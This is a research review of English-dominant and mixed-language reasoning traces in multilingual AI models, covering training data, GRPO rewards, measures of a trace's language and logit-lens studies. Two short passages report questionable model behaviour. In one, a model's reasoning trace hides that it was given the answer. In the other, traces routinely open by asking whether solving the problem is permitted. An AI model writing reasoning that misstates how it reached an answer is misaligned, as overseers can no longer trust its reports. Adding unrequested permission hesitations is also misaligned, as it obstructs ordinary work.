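# English-dominant reasoning in multilingual AI models and rewards for language consistency

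## Reasoning traces, their languages and how the models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. When the question is in a language other than English, the working is often in English or a mixture of languages. For example, a model given a multiple-choice question in Greek begins with something like "We need to answer a multiple-choice question in Greek...", works through the options in the same way, and ends with an answer line in Greek. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that opening from models not yet adapted to Greek. Across 1,000 Greek questions, none of the working counted as Greek, which required at least 90% of the letters to be in Greek script. Only 4.2% of it was plain English. Typically, about a third of the letters were Greek, in sentences with an English structure.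 A Greek speaker who knows no English can read the answer but cannot follow how the model reached it.

Researchers call a model's working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) defines it, for annotators from outside the field, as "the step-by-step sequence of intermediate thoughts or operations" that leads to the final answer. Models separate the trace from the answer with special markers or write the two into separate channels, so software can hide the trace, score it, or check its language without altering the answer.

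The prompt language is the language of the user's question, the reasoning language is that of the trace, and the answer language is that of the final answer. In the Greek case, the prompt and answer languages are Greek and the reasoning language is mostly English. A model does native-language reasoning when it reasons in the prompt language.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *Think Natively* that reasoning models often fall back on English for both the trace and the answer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined the languages of the trace and the answer separately on competition mathematics in many languages. It found that most models reasoned mainly in English whatever the prompt language. Partial exceptions included Chinese and Russian for some models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In one analysis, a large Qwen3 model was the only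 model compared that reasoned and answered entirely in the target language.

### Where the English comes from

Developers build a reasoning model in stages, and English dominates the data at each of them.

In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Much of the text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes a large archive of web pages. About 40% of the documents in that archive are in English. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented and started a project in December 2024 to add more pages in other languages. Model developers have instead increased the share of English. Takase and Honda (2026) point out in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that English made up about 90% of the pretraining text of Llama 2, a model Meta released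 in 2023.

Few developers publish the language breakdown of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it for several open models. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from only the start-of-text marker, then ran a language identifier over the output. The method assumes that a model generating text without a prompt produces languages in roughly the proportions of its training data. The estimated English share was much higher than in Common Crawl, even for models that their developers present as multilingual. For two sizes of Llama 2, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 with the distribution Meta had reported. This supports the estimated order of the languages, but a rank correlation cannot confirm the exact size of the English share.

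*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives two reasons why developers add more English to an archive that is already weighted towards it: English web text is abundant, varied and of good quality, and most applications are in English, so developers protect English performance first. The paper also reports on small models trained on 30 languages with different shares of English. Their ability to predict non-English text held roughly steady until English reached about 40% of the data. On this evidence, training data can include a good deal of English before other languages suffer, but far less than 90%.

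Researchers also usually distinguish between high-resource languages, such as English or Chinese, and low-resource ones, such as Swahili or Telugu, by how much text is available. The boundary is loose. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use "low-resource" in their title but describe Greek, an official EU language with open models of its own, as mid-resource.

After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example texts. For a reasoning model, each example contains a question, a full trace and an answer, so the language of the traces matters. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews the public collections of these examples. OpenThoughts3, one of the most widely used, is entirely in English, as is the first release of NVIDIA's data for its Nemotron models. For the second release, NVIDIA translated the questions and answers into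 Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese but left the traces in English. A model that imitates this data learns the pattern seen in the Greek case, with an English trace between a question and an answer in the user's language. Alibaba has not released the data for Qwen3, so nobody outside the company can say what mix of languages it contained.

The obvious remedy would be to write or translate traces in other languages, but these are in short supply. *ReasonXL* (2026) describes the existing reasoning collections as mostly English, small, or lacking traces. Machine translation also has problems. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) translated an English collection into five more languages, with about 500,000 examples in each. The translating model often got stuck in loops on the longest examples, and in a small but steady fraction of cases it translated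 the question and the answer but silently dropped the trace.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a different problem. When a model was asked to translate a chain of thought, it tended to return a tidy summary that left out the false starts and corrections that make a trace useful for training. They instead had commercial models solve each question from scratch in Greek, and kept a trace only if its final answer matched the known answer. The questions still came from English datasets.

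The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces its own attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so no one has to supply traces for the model to copy. The best-known account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model of that name from the Chinese company DeepSeek and an experimental predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained the predecessor without SFT, using only two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program can check by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The other was for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

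Neither reward depended on the language of the trace, so a correct number received the same reward after an English trace as after a Chinese one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes combined the two languages within a single trace, which is called language mixing. For the released model, DeepSeek alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a first round of SFT was followed by reinforcement learning with an added language-consistency reward (a reward for keeping the trace in a required language), then by SFT on about 800,000 examples and a final round of reinforcement learning.

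RLVR has also been mostly English, although it needs no example traces and so might seem the easiest stage to run in other languages. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues call current studies heavily English-centric. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), Dobler and others had already made the same criticism of the available training problems and published recipes, and they built a generator of checkable problems in 14 languages to help fill the gap.

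### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most experiments on reasoning language use the RLVR method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same question.

The model first samples a group of complete attempts, each with its own trace and answer. Such an attempt is a rollout. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for DeepSeek-R1, and Dobler and colleagues sampled 8. A program then gives every rollout a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

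$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, the number of standard deviations by which its reward is above or below the group's mean. In the last step, training adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

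Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Greek arithmetic problem and gets two right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct attempt's advantage is larger when fewer attempts succeed, so training reinforces it more strongly.

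If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, each one's score equals the average, so the correctness reward provides no training signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only training questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

The standard version of GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so it cannot separate the step that solved the problem from the language around it. If the two successful traces in the example happened to be in English, training raises the probability of writing English in that context as well as the probability of doing the sum correctly. A developer can instead raise the advantage of the Greek traces by adding a language-consistency reward to $r_i$, without changing the rest of the procedure, provided the group contains some Greek.

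Two further parts of the method limit how fast the model changes. Clipping caps how much a single update can gain from making a rollout more or less probable. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a very small weight and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, and Dobler and colleagues left the penalty out. The older method from which GRPO derives uses a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

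### The test sets

Four collections of questions come up repeatedly in this literature.

- MGSM consists of 250 school arithmetic problems that human translators took from English into ten other languages.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, in which every answer is a number.
- GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
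- PolyMath offers mathematics problems in many languages at four levels of difficulty, the lowest of which Dobler and colleagues consider roughly comparable to MGSM.

The MGSM problems are the same in every language, so differences in score reflect the language and not the arithmetic. In Takase and Honda's runs, one Qwen3 model scored 95.6% in English, 77.6% in Japanese and 74.4% in Swahili. MGSM scores normally count only the final answer, so the same answer to a Swahili problem gets the same mark whether the model reasoned in English or Swahili. Identifying the reasoning language requires examining the traces separately.

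Models are trained largely on English data at every stage, so an English trace after a Greek question is unsurprising. This does not fully explain why English prevails even when a model can write good Greek, or when in training it becomes dominant. Reasoning in the user's language sometimes lowers accuracy, and estimates of the loss vary widely. Whether a developer should accept that loss depends partly on who will read the trace. A Greek user who wants to check an answer needs a Greek trace, while an engineer or safety researcher inspecting the same model may be better served by an English one.

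## What it means to say that a model reasons in English

The claim that a model reasons in English can be about the text it writes or the computation that produces the text. The first meaning is that the reasoning trace is in English, which anyone with the trace can check. The second is that the model's internal states, between taking in the question and choosing the next word, are closer to English than to any other language. Checking this requires access to the model's parameters and a way to interpret the states.

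Researchers sometimes infer the language a model computes in from the language it writes in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports English traces for questions in other languages and concludes that the models' mistakes of logic and fact also occur in English. The traces alone cannot establish this, because a model might write English even though its intermediate states are no closer to English than to Chinese, or write Chinese even though they are closer to English. There is some evidence for each case, but none is conclusive.

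### The default language of the trace

The round-trip study examined traces on two test sets. MT-AIME24 consists of AIME problems from 2024, translated from English. INCLUDE has multiple-choice questions on regional knowledge, taken from sources in each language, which is useful because translated problems might themselves make a model more likely to reason in English. The study tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.7 from Z.ai and MiMo-V2-Flash from Xiaomi. The ranges below show variation across prompt languages.

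| Model | Traces on MT-AIME24 | Traces on INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | almost entirely English | 89–100% English |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | mostly English, especially for Swahili | 100% in the prompt language |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93–100% English | 92–100% English |
| GPT-OSS-120B | almost entirely English | 91–99% English |
| GLM-4.7 | 93–100% English for most languages | 92–100% English |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 33–100% in the prompt language | 33–100% in the prompt language |

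English also dominates on INCLUDE, so translation is not the main cause. MiMo-V2-Flash is the clearest exception. On INCLUDE, it reasons in the native language in 100% of Telugu cases, 84% of Spanish cases and 60% of Bengali cases.

The INCLUDE result for Qwen3-235B-Thinking is harder to interpret because it is the opposite of the model's behaviour on MT-AIME24 and fits poorly with the paper's general statement that models almost always default to English. If the figure is right, the default language depends on the task as well as the model.

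Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured the default before and after training, which helps separate what a model usually does from what it can do. They used four models: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each has 21 to 36 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time, so they take roughly the same amount of computation to run.

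The Greek training corpus had 118,092 examples, half of them with traces. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained for one pass through the data with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For the released models, they also kept the English original of each translated problem, with an English trace, alongside the Greek version, so that the model would reason in the language of the question instead of always in Greek.

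In a larger run of 5,156 questions, the Qwen and GPT-OSS base models still produced no Greek traces before training. After SFT, between 97.4% and 98.1% of traces counted as Greek, depending on the model. The retrained models still reasoned in English on every English question. Both researchers work for the company that releases the retrained models, so they have an interest in the result. But the measure is a simple count of letters and the models are public, so others can repeat the measurement.

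Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained an earlier version of the Qwen model on Greek traces without the English counterparts. When they explicitly told it to reason in English about Greek questions, it did so in 0 of 1,000 cases. With the paired data, Qwen obeyed 44.8% of the time and GPT-OSS 62.5%, while the two Nemotron models never did. The same data and recipe therefore gave all four models the same default, but instructions overrode it much more often in some models than in others.

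### Asking for a language and getting another

Models without this kind of training also ignore such requests. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, told six models which language to think in and ran a language detector on the traces. For one of them, Distilled-R1-32B, they published the full matrix of requested against actual languages on AIME problems. DeepSeek made this model by training a smaller one on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the combinations are:

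| Requested language | Prompt language | Detected language of the traces |
|---|---|---|
| English | French | 100% English |
| French | French | 96.7% English, 3.3% French |
| French | Swahili | 70.0% English, 30.0% French |
| German | German | 96.4% German |
| German | French | 83.6% English, 16.4% German |
| Japanese | Japanese | 80.2% Chinese, 8.8% Japanese |
| Japanese | German | 56.0% English, 41.0% Chinese |
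| Japanese | Swahili | 54.3% English, 25.2% Japanese, 11.9% Chinese |
| Russian | Russian | 99.8% Russian |

Requests in French for French reasoning nearly always produced English reasoning. Qi and colleagues saw the same problem with the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. When asked to reason in Japanese, the model reasoned mostly in Chinese for questions in nine of the eleven prompt languages. For questions in the other two, German and Swahili, it most commonly reasoned in English.

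"Defaults to English" is too simple a description of this model. When it didn't reason in the requested language, it nearly always used English or Chinese instead, which Qi and colleagues connect with its training data. But it usually reasoned in Russian when asked to, and it reasoned in German on request when the question was also in German.

The model could write in French and Japanese but tended not to on hard problems. Qi and colleagues also tried starting the trace themselves with a sentence in the requested language, along the lines of "By request, I will start thinking in French". On AIME, this raised the average share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% but lowered accuracy. On the much easier MGSM problems, the share was already 94% without the added sentence.

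### How researchers identify the language

Such percentages depend on how a researcher decides which language a trace is in, and the studies here use different methods.

Qi and colleagues ran langdetect, an open-source program that compares the character sequences in a text with those typical of each language and reports the most likely match. The language-matching rate is the share of traces that langdetect assigns to the required language. A detector can distinguish languages that share an alphabet, such as French and English, but a single label for a whole trace doesn't show whether the trace mixes languages. Detectors also make mistakes. When Qi and colleagues requested Chinese, langdetect classified between 3% and 11% of the traces as neither Chinese nor English. It seems more likely that langdetect misclassified Chinese than that a model regularly switched to a third language.

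Kirouane and Petrocheilos counted letters instead. Their measure for a trace $t$ is

$$g(t) = \frac{\mathrm{GR}(t)}{\mathrm{GR}(t) + \mathrm{LA}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{GR}(t)$ is the number of Greek letters and $\mathrm{LA}(t)$ the number of Latin ones. They first remove code and mathematical notation, which would otherwise make a technical trace look English. A trace counts as Greek if $g$ is at least 0.9, as English if it is at most 0.1, and as mixed in between. This works because Greek has its own alphabet, and would be no use for telling French from English.

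*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) used a much looser test for Japanese. A trace passed if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a script used in Japanese but not in Chinese. This avoids mistaking Chinese for Japanese, but a trace in another language can pass by quoting a single word that contains hiragana.

Suppose a model writes this trace (an invented example):

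> We need the total price. りんごは三個あります。Each apple costs 120 yen, so the total is 360 yen.

The Japanese sentence means "There are three apples." A detector run on the whole trace would most likely return English, since most of the text is English. The trace has 10 Japanese characters and 51 Latin letters, so the Japanese share of the script is 10/61, or about 16%, which counts as mixed under the cut-offs from the Greek study. Eight of the ten Japanese characters are hiragana, so the trace passes Jinnai's test and counts as Japanese.

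| Method | Result for the example |
|---|---|
| Detector on the whole trace | English (most likely) |
| Share of characters, cut-offs 0.1 and 0.9 | mixed (16% Japanese) |
| At least one hiragana character | Japanese |

Counting words instead of characters gives another figure. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so the researcher first has to split the sentence into words. One standard method gives six Japanese words and fourteen English ones, a Japanese share of 30%.

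The choice of method can greatly change the results on real data. In the Greek study, 0% of the base-model traces count as Greek under the 0.9 cut-off. Only 4.2% fell below the 0.1 cut-off and counted as English, so at least 95.8% contained some Greek letters. A test modelled on Jinnai's, requiring only one Greek letter, would have classified nearly all the traces as Greek. Differences in method may also explain part of the gap between that 4.2% and the 89–100% English that the round-trip study reports for Qwen3-32B on INCLUDE, although the models and questions also differ.

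On a Japanese version of GPQA, Jinnai found hiragana in 34% of traces from Qwen3-8B and 73% of those from Swallow, a version of that model with further pretraining on Japanese text. These figures are upper limits on how often the models reasoned in Japanese, since a trace that only quotes a Japanese phrase from the question would also count. Jinnai then trained Swallow to write Japanese traces. Every trace from the resulting model, CAT-Thinking, contained hiragana on every test set, including the English ones. Hiragana alone would be weak evidence that the traces were written in Japanese, but the examples Jinnai published are in Japanese throughout.

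The result also depends on which text is tested. The saved output of the Nemotron models in the Greek study did not separate the trace from the answer, so the scored text included a required answer line in Greek. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed this line, the Nemotron models' measured compliance with the instruction to reason in English stayed at 0%, but Qwen's rose from 44.8% to 49.5%.

These measures each cover a whole trace, so none of them shows where the language changes. A long trace can pass the 0.9 cut-off with an entire paragraph in English. To find such passages, Kirouane and Petrocheilos hand-labelled the language of each sentence in about 150 traces per condition.

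### The language of the computation

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates through a stack of layers. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to the earlier layers:

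$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output step, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result, $p_\ell$, is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. A researcher can then see whether the most likely tokens at that layer are English.

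The best-known early result comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English that predates reasoning models. The tasks had a single correct next word and no English in the prompt or output, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" still tended to become more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only towards the final layers.

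Wendler and colleagues interpreted the middle layers as working with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates everything into English and back. The logit lens cannot show which account is right, because it can only return tokens. Even if a hidden state represented a flower in no particular language, the logit lens would still produce a word for it, and in a model trained mostly on English that word may well be "flower".

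Jinnai applied the method to reasoning models. He compared Qwen3-8B, Swallow and CAT-Thinking on 50 prompts from each of four test sets (30 for AIME), and looked at the five most likely tokens in each layer at the start of the trace. On GPQA in English, Qwen3-8B shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones.

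This gives some support to the opposite case from Llama 2. None of Swallow's traces on these questions contained hiragana, and Jinnai describes the model as reasoning in English. But through most of its layers, Swallow leaned about as far away from English as a model that goes on to write Japanese. For Swallow, at least, English in the trace seems to reflect a late step more than the computation as a whole.

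Jinnai warns that the evidence is suggestive and does not show what causes the model's behaviour. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so he could not assign those tokens to one language and counted tokens only as English or non-English. The two similar curves could therefore hide a real difference. When he inspected the tokens by hand, CAT-Thinking's tokens seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while Swallow's and Qwen3-8B's included many Chinese ones. If so, the training changed more than the last few layers, as Jinnai concludes, but the curves cannot confirm it.

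Another reason for caution is that he measured only the first token of each trace. After training, 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's GPQA traces opened with a stock question, in Japanese, about whether it was permitted to solve this type of problem. The GPQA measurement therefore captures the start of that phrase, before any work on the question. The layers might look different in the middle of a calculation.

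A trace may also not describe the model's computation at all, whatever language it is in. To create training examples for tool use, Jinnai gave the model the correct answer in its instructions and told it to respond on the basis of its own judgement. The model wrote Japanese traces that appeared to work towards the answer and did not mention that it already had it. The instruction partly invited this omission, but the example shows that a fluent trace can leave out what determined the answer. A trace in Japanese or English is therefore weak evidence that the model worked the problem out in that language.

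### Models that hide their traces

All the measurements above come from models whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the raw traces of its main reasoning models since it released the first, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic and Google introduced summaries for their leading models in 2025.

When a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, outsiders cannot verify the language of the trace unless the company gives them access to it. The summary can be in Greek for a Greek user whether the trace was in Greek, English or a mixture. The number of reasoning tokens billed does not identify the language either. Outsiders also cannot use the logit lens to check the language of the computation without access to the model's hidden states and output matrix.

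The closest available evidence on OpenAI's closed models is indirect and comes from its GPT-OSS models, whose reasoning traces are open. On INCLUDE, at least 91% of those traces were in English for every prompt language. English is therefore a reasonable guess for the closed models, but OpenAI may have trained them on different data and with different rewards, and the Qwen3 results show that models from one family can differ.

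## Language mixing and the shift toward English during training

Language mixing and cross-lingual collapse can both put English into the reasoning traces of a model that is answering questions in another language. Mixing occurs within a single trace, as when a Chinese solution includes an English technical term. Collapse happens over the course of training, so that a model that starts out reasoning in Ukrainian about Ukrainian questions may reason about them in English a few hundred updates later.

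Language mixing and collapse into English can each occur without the other. A model that has fully collapsed writes its traces only in English, so they contain no mixing. A model can also keep using English terms in Chinese reasoning without shifting further towards English. Researchers mainly want to know whether mixing helps the model solve problems, and why a reward for correct answers would cause collapse at all.

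### Which traces mix languages

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at secondary-school and early university level. They used English and Chinese versions of each problem. Before counting, they removed formulas, function names and single letters.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, switched language at least once in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts and in 0.6% of its responses to English ones. An average response to a Chinese prompt contained 7.22 switches, but only 4.28% of its tokens were English. The typical trace was therefore in Chinese with short English insertions. Li and colleagues describe four patterns:

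- The model uses an English word or phrase where it is more precise or shorter. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, it wrote "undefined", which takes one token. The two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".
- It uses English names for technical concepts, such as "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division".
- It uses English stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer", which may come from its SFT examples.
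- It changes language completely when it gets stuck. This mostly happens on hard problems, and the model often fails to solve them anyway.

Readers can see where a reasoning trace switches languages, but any explanation of why it switches is an interpretation. A model may use the English word "undefined" because it is precise, or only because English mathematics was more common in its training data.

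Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered more languages. They used exam questions in 15 languages and logic puzzles in six. The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and they become harder as the number of characters rises from two to eight. A language detector labelled each line of a trace. Wang and colleagues averaged the language shares over a set of questions and calculated the entropy of the result:

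$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of language $\ell$. Entropy is zero if everything is in one language and rises as the shares become more even. It is an imperfect measure of mixing because it can be high when no single trace mixes languages, for example if half the traces for a set of Hindi questions are entirely in Hindi and half entirely in English. It also doesn't detect a complete switch to English, since entropy is zero if every trace for those questions is in English.

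By this measure, mixing was greatest when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. For Arabic puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced lines in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers stayed mostly in the prompt language. Entropy also rose with difficulty. For the same model, it was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on secondary-school and 0.39 on university mathematics. Entropy was higher for science and mathematics than for the humanities, but part of that difference may arise because the detector is less reliable on lines of mostly symbols.

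### Which stage of training produces mixing

Li and colleagues also compared related models from different stages of training. On Chinese prompts, the pretrained model behind QwQ mixed languages in 14.8% of responses. The rate was 8.8% for a version with SFT and training on human preferences, and 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, which had been through RLVR. They conclude that RLVR triggers language mixing. People who write or rate example answers prefer a single language, but a reward for correctness doesn't penalize mixing.

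The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without a language reward, mixed languages in 10.9% of responses to Chinese prompts, while DeepSeek-R1, trained with one, mixed them in 27.1%. DeepSeek reported the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues suggest the discrepancy may come from their own use of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary because the released models differ in more than one stage of training.

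SFT can also increase mixing. Wang and colleagues compared three models with the versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. Average entropy on the puzzles rose for all three, from 0.07 to 0.23 for the largest model. Whether SFT reduces or increases mixing probably depends on the training examples.

The most direct evidence about RLVR comes from a single training run, Tina-Open-RS1, which applied GRPO to a small distilled model. Li and colleagues had each checkpoint from the run answer English problems from MATH500. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses had a higher average score than single-language responses at four of the five checkpoints that produced both, for example 0.438 against 0.281 at the start. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, 0.611 against 0.555.

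Under GRPO, mixing would spread if mixed responses scored higher on average, but the scores wouldn't show that the mixing itself made those responses better. The prompts in this run were in English, so the model was moving away from purely English reasoning. A correctness reward evidently doesn't always push a model towards reasoning only in English.

### Whether mixing helps

To test the effect of language mixing, Li and colleagues blocked English tokens at every step while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts, so it had to write everything except the mathematics in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

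The same restriction raised accuracy on a second test, Gaokao Cloze, which consists of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from China's university entrance examination. Without restrictions, the model scored 87.7% on the Chinese version and 84.3% on the English one, so switching into English may have moved it away from its stronger language for these problems.

This experiment changes the language directly, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of responses that happen to be mixed or unmixed. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, blocking tokens may itself harm performance, because it forces the model to continue with less likely words. The 5.6-point loss comes from suddenly restricting a model that normally mixes languages, and a model trained to reason only in Chinese might lose less.

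Li and colleagues then tested individual switches by generating responses with and without a switch at a given position and comparing the final answers. Of the switches they tested on Gaokao Cloze, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 10% did the reverse. They trained a small network to predict the effect of a switch from the model's internal states, and used it to block or force switches as the model generated text. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze. Each test split of Gaokao Cloze held only about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one problem, and any benefit from controlling switches this way is hard to distinguish from chance.

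Wang and colleagues instead blocked entire writing systems. On the logic puzzles, they restricted the traces of three distilled models to particular scripts but did not restrict the final answers. Using Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi questions by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions, and all three languages had the lowest accuracy with their native script. For English, French and Chinese questions, accuracy with the native script was about the same as with no restriction, and a different script lowered it.

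Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing just one. This suggests that the Hindi, Arabic and Japanese results improved because the models reasoned in a language they handled well, and that mixing two such languages added nothing. The Chinese result differs from the 5.6-point loss on MATH500. This may be partly because knights-and-knaves puzzles need little technical vocabulary, but the two experiments also used different models.

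Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause with the logit lens. For Hindi puzzles, the most likely tokens in nearly all layers of the 70-billion-parameter model were in Latin script, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the traces. The two had correlations of 0.72 to nearly 1 across three models and two prompt languages. However, each correlation uses only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate. The result is consistent with an internal preference for Latin script causing English in the trace, but Wang and colleagues did not test in this experiment whether changing the internal states would change the trace.

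### Balanced and dense mixing

Two traces can contain the same amount of English and mix it very differently. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, measured this with several statistics from research on human bilingual speech. One describes how evenly the trace divides between languages:

$$M = \frac{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}{(N-1)\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of languages and $p_j$ is the share of words in language $j$. $M$ is 0 if all the words are in one language and 1 if every language has an equal share. A separate statistic, the density of switching, is the proportion of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes.

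A trace with 100 words of English followed by 100 words of Swahili has the maximum balance, 1, but it switches language once in 199 pairs of adjacent words, a density of about 0.005. If the two languages alternated word by word, the balance and density would both be 1.

Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. The traces were mainly in English for most prompt languages, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to mostly Chinese traces. In many language switches, the model quoted a phrase from the question in its original language, then translated or discussed it in another. Switches that used words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, but the density of switches had no significant effect on correctness.

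They then analysed 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned variants in seven languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba. The statistical model accounted for differences between models, languages and questions.

| Feature of the trace | Coefficient for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Mostly in English, compared with mostly in the prompt language | +0.43 |
| Switches use words with the right meaning | +0.18 |
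| Balanced mix of languages | +0.18 |
| Dense switching | −0.10 |
| Switches read fluently | −0.07 |

The coefficients are in log odds. A value of 0.43 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 61%. The result for density differs from the earlier one, in which density had no significant effect. Lin and Jurgens attribute such differences to the change of models, languages and data.

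These correlations may not be causal. Another language model rated the meaning and fluency of the switches, and it may have given lower marks to traces that contained other mistakes. A good understanding of a question may also lead a model to translate its terms correctly and to solve it, without the translation causing the correct answer.

To go beyond correlation, Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned the models on six kinds of data, including traces in the prompt language, traces in English, mixed traces, and translation into English without reasoning. Training on translation changed the mixing most, making switches more accurate and less dense, while training on example traces changed almost nothing. Translation training also raised accuracy in the low-resource languages by 1.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11).

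Because the researchers controlled the training, the experiment is good evidence that translation practice changes how models mix languages and slightly improves their accuracy. The evidence that the change in mixing causes the improvement is weaker. Lin and Jurgens estimated this link with mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among possible routes, which depends on assumptions that the experiment doesn't test. Translation practice could also improve accuracy by helping a model understand an Igbo question, however it mixes languages afterwards.

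### Language choice as exploration

Another reason to let a model reason in any language is that it may try different approaches to a problem in different languages. Attempts in several languages could then find correct solutions that repeated attempts in English would miss.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested this by giving models the same questions in up to 17 languages. They counted how often at least one answer was correct, and compared this with repeated attempts at the English question and with attempts at English paraphrases. With 17 attempts at each GPQA question, the multilingual set scored about 8 points higher. With four attempts, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered 70.0% of questions correctly at least once when the languages were chosen at random, compared with 65.9% for repeated English and 66.7% for English paraphrases.

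Answers that differ more from one another will score better on this measure even if none of them reflects better reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so four independent random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time. A user also needs a single answer, and the multilingual advantage disappeared when Gao and colleagues chose the most common answer of the four. Accuracy was 51.7% for the multilingual set, 53.6% for repeated English and 52.8% for paraphrases. Asking the model to judge its own answers, or prompting it to use several languages, did not reliably help either.

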